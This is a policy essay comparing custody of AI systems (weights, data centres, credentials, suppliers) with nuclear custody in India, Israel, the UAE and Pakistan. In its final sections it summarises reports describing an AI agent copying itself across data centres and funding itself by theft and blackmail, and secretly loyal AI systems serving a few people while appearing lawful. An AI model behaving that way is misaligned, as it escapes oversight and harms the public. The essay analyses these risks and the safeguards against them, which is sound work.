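A trained AI model is a large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights and powerful enough computers can run the model without asking permission. Most users have neither, so they send requests over the internet to a company that runs the model for them. They identify themselves with an access credential, such as a key or password, which the company can cancel.

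Custody of an AI system covers the weights, the computers that run them and the access credentials, which are often held by different organisations. The right to approve a use is separate from custody, as it is with a nuclear weapon. A health minister can approve a model for reading X-rays while a company abroad holds the weights, computers and credentials.

The weights are the closest match to a warhead's core, because the system does nothing without them, but people can copy them. A model with 105 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 210 gigabytes and fits on a pocket-sized disk. A guard can detect the theft of a plutonium core by counting the cores, but this doesn't work for copied weights because the original stays in place. The computers are easier to guard and to count, because they fill buildings, use a lot of power and depend on chips that few companies can design.

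### India's ministry and its start-ups

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology directs India's civilian AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, which has a budget of about 104 billion rupees. It works mainly through private companies. ANI (2026), in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*, reports that the ministry had selected 20 proposals for Indian AI models and approved 15 outside providers of time on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most models. By August 2026 the ministry had granted 237 projects about 9.3 million hours of GPU time. The shared pool had more than 45,000 GPUs by June, according to Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026). At that size, the grants would use the whole pool for less than nine days.

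Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, used the subsidised time to train a model with 105 billion weights, which it published in February 2026, according to CIOL's *Sarvam AI Defends Foreign Model Hosting, Says Token Factory Uses Private GPU* (2026). The state covered 40 per cent of the price by paying the chip suppliers. In return, it may also take a 1 to 2 per cent stake in Sarvam, far too little to choose the company's managers, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*.

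In November 2026 critics attacked Sarvam for selling access to Chinese models. Aryan (2026) reports in *Sarvam hosting China AI models doesn't violate India AI Mission* that S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, saw no breach of the mission's principles. The Chinese developers had published the weights, so Sarvam could run the models on chips in India that it had procured privately. Krishnan said the government itself used such services because they keep its data in the country, according to NDTV's *No Misuse Of IndiaAI Support By Sarvam AI*.

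The chips are foreign, and American companies dominate the cloud services on which most Indian AI runs. Krishnan did not expect American export limits to affect India much, since he thought the US government saw India as a trusted partner. Since 2019 a separate Defence AI Council under the defence minister has overseen the armed forces' AI projects, and a project agency in the defence ministry carries them out. In July 2022 the minister presented 75 AI products for military use, in fields from speech analysis to logistics. India therefore has no single custodian of AI, and the ministry that pays for much of the civilian work holds very little of it.

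### Israel's AI directorate

Israel put its National AI Directorate in the Prime Minister's Office, which is also formally responsible for nuclear matters. But the Minhal, the old secret nuclear agency, started with a working reactor and a weapons laboratory, while the directorate has a public plan and few machines. Its head, Askal, is a retired brigadier general who commanded Unit 9900, the army's visual intelligence unit. Globes' *Israel AI Directorate unveils modest national plan* reports that his staff came from the defence ministry, the finance ministry and the Prime Minister's Office.

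The plan is smaller than the previous one, in which Jacob Nagel, another retired brigadier general, proposed spending 25 billion shekels over five years, including on a supercomputer with 60,000 Nvidia chips. The version from Israel's National AI Directorate has no itemised budget. The directorate promises at least 100,000 advanced chips, starting with 5,000, but leaves the private market to lead the work (*Israel Launches National AI Action Plan*, 2026). By November Askal was asking for about 300,000, a third of them for universities, government, start-ups and the defence sector. Wrobel reports in *Israel must build own AI infrastructure or risk dependence on foreign tech* that this would cost 2 to 5 billion dollars a year and that the government had committed none of it.

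Askal wants Israeli systems because foreign suppliers can withdraw theirs. In June 2026 the American company Anthropic temporarily restricted access to its most powerful models to comply with an order from the US Department of Commerce. Israel's armed forces had already lost a service this way. In September 2025 Microsoft said that it had disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, after press reports that military intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' telephone calls on Microsoft's computers. The army develops much of its own AI software, but in that case an American company held the machines and the credentials, and its executives decided to stop the use.

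### The UAE's borrowed chips

State funds back the UAE's main AI company, G42, whose shareholders include Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake. Its chairman in 2025 was Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser and a brother of the president. He also chaired MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, and the council that sets the emirate's AI policy. None of the other three countries has put so much of its AI under one man. The state-owned arms group EDGE develops autonomous weapons for the armed forces.

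The family doesn't control access to the chips. In July 2026 the US Commerce Department let G42 and its cloud division, Core42, buy the most advanced American chips without an export licence, but only until 6 April 2027. After that they must have become US companies or obtained fresh approval, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). The condition takes up 17 of the rule's roughly 5,000 words, and the rule doesn't explain what becoming a US company involves. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that American export lawyers said they had never seen such language. It could mean registering in an American state or selling a majority of the shares, which G42 has reportedly explored.

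The rule also gave eight American companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, the same freedom for their own sites in the UAE. Much of the computing there will therefore belong to foreigners or depend on them, whatever G42 decides. Essaid (2026), in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, suggests that uncertainty over American policy could also help Gulf technology companies, since customers may look for alternatives. But G42 also needs American approval.

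The war with Iran exposed a different weakness, the vulnerability of data centres to attack. In March 2026 strikes hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and in September Amazon said it could not restore data held only in one of the affected zones. The UAE had planned a single 5-gigawatt AI campus near Abu Dhabi. Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the government was revising the plan (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). According to Stan's *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (2026), the new version replaces the ten-square-mile site with smaller, hardened ones.

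### Who would control an AI system in Karakoram-01

Pakistan's IT minister is supposed to be the civilian in charge of AI policy. The 2025 national AI policy created a council under the minister to oversee its implementation, according to Arab News' *Pakistan unveils national AI policy to boost innovation, jobs and ethical governance*. ProPakistani's *Govt Forms Pakistan's First-Ever AI Council to Guide Policy, Funding* (2026) reported that the ministry was still collecting nominations for the council in February 2026.

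The computers are closer to the armed forces. On 24 July 2026, the day he appointed General Raza to the National Strategic Command, Shehbaz Sharif opened Karakoram-01, a data centre on the edge of Islamabad. He thanked Field Marshal Munir for his leadership, according to Geo News' *Pakistan's 'first-ever' Sky47 AI data centre inaugurated* (2026). Startup.pk's *What Is Sky47?* (2026) reports that Mari Energies, an oil and gas company, controls Sky47, the company that runs the centre. It also reports that Mari's largest shareholder, with about 40 per cent, is the Fauji Foundation, a welfare trust run by the military.

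Control of an AI system can be divided into the same five powers as control of a nuclear weapon. Suppose a federal ministry uses Karakoram-01 to run a model that sorts tax records.

The ministry could download a published model's weights and load them onto Sky47's machines. Sky47 would then have a copy too, and only encryption would stop its staff from using it.

Sky47 has custody of the computers, and the Chinese company ZTE supplied the core equipment. Experts disagree about how much influence this gives ZTE, according to a Nikkei Asia report relayed by the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Habibullah Khan, a specialist in the digital economy, said that ZTE only delivered the equipment and that Sky47 keeps the encryption keys and manages access. Others expected Pakistani agencies to turn to ZTE for advice and to come under pressure to accommodate China.

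*Operational command.* Sky47's managers decide which machines run, who may log in and what happens when something breaks.

*Use authority.* The ministry decides what the model is used for, within any rules the IT minister's council makes. It may have little choice about where the model runs, because the prime minister has told all federal agencies to start using the centre immediately.

Sky47's shareholders choose its board. A resolution by Mari Energies indicates that Mari holds 60 per cent of Sky47 through a subsidiary, so the foundation's indirect share is about 24 per cent. The government and a state oil company together hold almost as much of Mari as the foundation does, and so have a similar indirect share of Sky47. On paper, a civilian government could contest appointments. But Mari's chairman is a retired lieutenant general, and the company secretary who signed its notice to the stock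 exchange, *Launch of Pakistan's First and Largest Purpose-built, AI-ready Data Center Campus* (2026), is a retired brigadier.

If Khan is right about the keys, one army-linked company could hold the weights, the computers and the credentials, just as the Strategic Plans Division both stores the warheads and manages the codes. A ministry could reduce the risk by encrypting its files with its own key, but the machines must decrypt the weights to run the model, and a determined operator might copy them then.

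Sky47 is not a monopoly. The state telecommunications corporation, headed by a retired major general, has a three-year agreement for the private company Data Vault to build GPU computing for the government, according to Express News' *Government Data to Remain Secure Within Pakistan*. The air force runs a technology park that is developing its own data centre with a private partner and Huawei equipment, and it opened an AI centre for military work in 2020. Civilian ministries are working with the Chinese company Alibaba on farm exports, cancer diagnosis and tax data, according to Geo News' *PM Shehbaz sets November deadline for AI-related projects under Alibaba partnership* (2026).

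All of this is small. Karakoram-01 draws 8.5 megawatts, compared with the 5,000 planned in the UAE. In March 2026, Umer put Pakistan's capacity at roughly 3,000 GPUs in one Karachi data centre (*The High Stakes of Pakistan's Push for AI Sovereignty*). He also warned that foreign providers see more of a system's performance and weaknesses than the country that uses it.

### Whether the first custodian stays

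Organisations that held the bomb early tended to keep it, and a data centre could become similarly hard to leave. Agencies that have moved their records to Karakoram-01, trained staff on its systems and closed their own server rooms will need money and a working alternative before they can leave.

An American rule reinforces this effect in the UAE. It names G42 and Core42, so a new Emirati company would need to apply for a licence to buy the best chips, while the incumbents would not.

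However, models are far easier to move than warheads. A government that dislikes its first custodian can copy the weights to another in an afternoon, or simply download them in the case of Sarvam's model. Computers also wear out or become outdated. Startup.pk puts the life of a server at three to five years, so a ministry has to choose a custodian again several times a decade, whereas Pakistan's warheads have stayed with the same organisation since about 2000.

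The offices in charge can be just as temporary. Netanyahu asked Nagel for a plan, then appointed Askal, who produced a smaller one. Before the election, the ruling Likud party announced that a businessman, Oren Dobronsky, would be responsible for AI in the next government. The Minhal lasted more than forty years partly because it had buildings, material and a secret budget that nobody else could take over quickly. The directorate has little that would stop a new prime minister from closing it.

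The lesson therefore applies best to data, trained staff and large buildings, but poorly to models. It is a reason to look closely at a long contract to host government records, even if the AI now running on them is unimpressive.

### Appointments and suppliers

Pakistan's prime minister chairs the National Command Authority, but the careers of the officers who serve it depend largely on the army chief. The IT minister could end up in a similar position as chair of Pakistan's AI Council. She would set the council's agenda, but the managers of the computers would owe their jobs to a company board led by retired officers.

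The argument is weaker where private or foreign firms hold the system, because no official appoints their managers. India's government has no say over who runs Sarvam or DeepSeek. Abu Dhabi's rulers can choose everyone at G42, but a decision in Washington could still end their supply of chips in April 2027. When Anthropic cut off access in June, foreign customers lost it regardless of who chaired their AI committees or who had appointed the chairman.

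A supplier's power to refuse resembles that of the physicist with the only key to the vault. That power could be useful if it stopped a government from misusing a system, as Microsoft's executives thought they were doing in 2025. But the supplier answers to its own government and shareholders, so citizens of the buying country have no say in when it refuses. The power ends once a government has the model weights and enough chips of its own, because nobody abroad can then switch off the systems it is running. Export limits can still slow further purchases.

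Appointments and supply probably matter at different stages. A state that rents its AI should worry most about the supplier, but once it owns its models and computers, it will matter a great deal who can hire and dismiss the people who run them. Pakistan's government is moving its own data in that direction, and Israel's directorate would like to.

### Separate parts in daily use

Keeping warheads in parts gave Israel's ministers time to think in October 1973. An AI system could also be divided among different bodies, with one holding the encrypted weights, another the decryption key, and a third the computers. All three would then have to cooperate to start the model, and any of them could stop a use that looked wrong.

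A nuclear weapon deters an enemy while it sits in storage, but an AI model is useful only when it is running. The state wants the model to read X-rays, plan oil drilling or sort intelligence at all hours, so its parts have to be put together on the first day and stay together. India and Israel kept their warheads in pieces for decades before submarines and sealed missiles began to erode the practice, but an AI system in daily use has no comparable period when its parts can be kept apart.

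The Indian models also show how easily one office can hold every part of an AI system. EKA-1, which the IT ministry unveiled in November 2026, can run on machines not connected to any outside network. This protects secrets well, but a ministry or regiment that installs it has the weights, computers and credentials in one room, and nobody outside can see how it uses them.

Separation can still work for particular uses. A government can let a model run freely on ordinary tasks but require a second person's approval before it does something dangerous, such as attacking a computer network or selecting a target. Abu Dhabi's state oil company, ADNOC, is trying a mild form of this. Under an agreement with OpenAI and G42 signed on 2 November 2026, AI will plan oil production and experts will keep control of the key decisions, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

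Such approvals could weaken in the same way as nuclear safeguards have. The company expects plans that once took months to take a few hours. An expert who receives hundreds of them has less time to check each one, and a rival who approves faster puts pressure on him to do the same. The pressure would be greater in a war, because an officer who takes ten minutes to approve each target may lose to an enemy whose system needs ten seconds. Pakistan's short-range missiles create the same problem over a much longer timescale.

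The ability to copy a model also changes the balance between "always" and "never". For its arsenal to survive an attack, Pakistan or India must build more warheads and storage sites, at great expense. The UAE can protect a model from Iranian missiles by keeping copies at several sites, but it then has to trust the staff at every site, and a thief can steal the model from whichever site is worst guarded.

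### Secrecy and parliaments

Secrecy left the legislatures of all three nuclear states weak. Without information or experts of their own, members could not check what ministers told them, and after a few decades they had little practice in questioning them.

Civilian AI has so far been more open. India's junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, answered questions in parliament about where the country's chips come from, and his ministry publishes the number of projects and GPU hours. Israel's directorate holds press conferences, which allowed Globes to compare its plan with the earlier one. In Pakistan, stock-exchange rules required Mari to disclose the launch of its data centre, so a journalist could trace the ownership to the Fauji Foundation, which nobody could do with the Strategic Plans Division.

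AI's wide range of uses also helps civilian oversight. A nuclear arsenal has one purpose and a tiny staff, whereas AI is already used in tax offices, hospitals, schools and oil companies, where unions, auditors, patients and competitors may notice a failure. Health and finance committees can ask about the systems in their own fields without waiting for a defence committee to share its secrets.

A company that hosts records for forty agencies may also become powerful without any one committee seeing more than a small part of its work. Commercial confidentiality can hide as much as official secrecy. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public did not show how much Gulf funds such as MGX owned, because none had reached the 5 per cent threshold for compulsory disclosure.

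The nuclear lesson applies most directly to military AI, because the armed forces classify it for the same reasons and it will use the same computers and companies as civilian AI. The UAE hardly tests the point, because its Federal National Council can only advise the rulers. In the other three countries, parliaments would find it easier to demand reports on military AI now, while the programmes are young, than to claim that right later. The Knesset began supervising Dimona around 1962 on terms that Ben-Gurion set, and much of that arrangement remains in place.

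### Arguments over the nuclear analogy

Writers on AI have drawn on nuclear history mostly for ideas about deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that great powers deter one another from racing for AI dominance by being ready to sabotage any project that could give one of them control. It compares this with the Cold War, when each side held back because the other could destroy it. It also warns that a single person who releases a capable AI agent without safeguards could cause a catastrophe. The agent might copy itself to scattered data centres and pay for its growth by theft and blackmail. If that is possible, custody matters even more for AI than for nuclear weapons, because a stolen bomb explodes once and cannot make another.

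Nuclear deterrence is an imperfect comparison because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. Sabotage of an AI project would have to come earlier, based on disputed intelligence about a rival's progress. The strikes on Amazon's centres in the UAE showed that an enemy can destroy data and machines, but a government with copies of its model elsewhere would be delayed but would still have the model.

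The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the analogy more broadly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, so preventing their spread would take extraordinary international cooperation. They add that trying to prevent it would concentrate AI in a few organisations and leave everyone else less able to cope with its failures.

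Each side can point to evidence from the four states. Indian companies and ministries run Chinese models that no government could now recall, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. But G42's deadline shows that one country can still ration the chips needed for the largest systems, much as suppliers once rationed uranium and reactors. The nuclear analogy is therefore most useful for chips and large data centres. It offers little guidance on models that anyone can download, because governments can no longer choose who holds them.

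### When software replaces the officers

The nuclear cases also bear on the risk of coups, because seizing an arsenal has always required accomplices, any of whom can refuse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the same point to power in general, arguing that the people a leader depends on can abandon or overthrow him. It warns that loyal automated armies and bureaucracies would remove this limit, making coups more likely. An automated force could also change hands without a coup if an enemy hacked it and took control of its weapons rather than only disabling them.

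*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, describes AI that is openly loyal to one leader, AI with a hidden loyalty, and a small group with sole access to the strongest systems. According to the summary in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a secretly loyal system would appear to serve the law while advancing the interests of a few people, and a few compromised systems could produce an entire AI workforce. Davidson and his co-authors think leaders inside AI projects pose the greatest risk, ahead of officials and foreign powers.

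Power could also shift without a conspiracy. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of AI that companies use internally, describes how governments that come to rely on advanced systems for critical work could gradually lose power to the companies that control those systems. Pakistan's prime ministers came to depend on the Strategic Plans Division in much the same way.

Davidson and his co-authors propose rules against using AI to seize power, technical checks that enforce them, audits for hidden loyalties, and wider sharing of information and access so that no small group has either to itself. These are close to the methods that kept nuclear weapons out of any one person's control. Israel's rule that two ministers must agree and India's division of warheads among organisations both force a plotter to persuade someone else.

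AI models can be copied, which creates a problem the nuclear states never had. If the defence ministry, the intelligence service and their auditor all run copies of one model, a hidden loyalty in that model would affect all three, and having separate organisations would offer little more protection than having one. A government could buy from several developers instead, but for Pakistan or India most of them would be foreign, and any of them could have put something in its model that local engineers would struggle to find. Running a Chinese model on Indian soil stops data from leaking out, as Krishnan said, but doesn't show how the model would behave in a crisis.

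How urgent this is depends on when software can do the work of the officers and officials who might now refuse orders. The public evidence from the four countries doesn't show any of them near that point, and the largest agreements there concern oil, tax records, exports and health. Governments still have time to decide that no single office may instruct, inspect and host a military AI system. The UAE would find that hardest, because in 2025 the same man was national security adviser, chairman of its largest AI company and head of the council that set policy for it.
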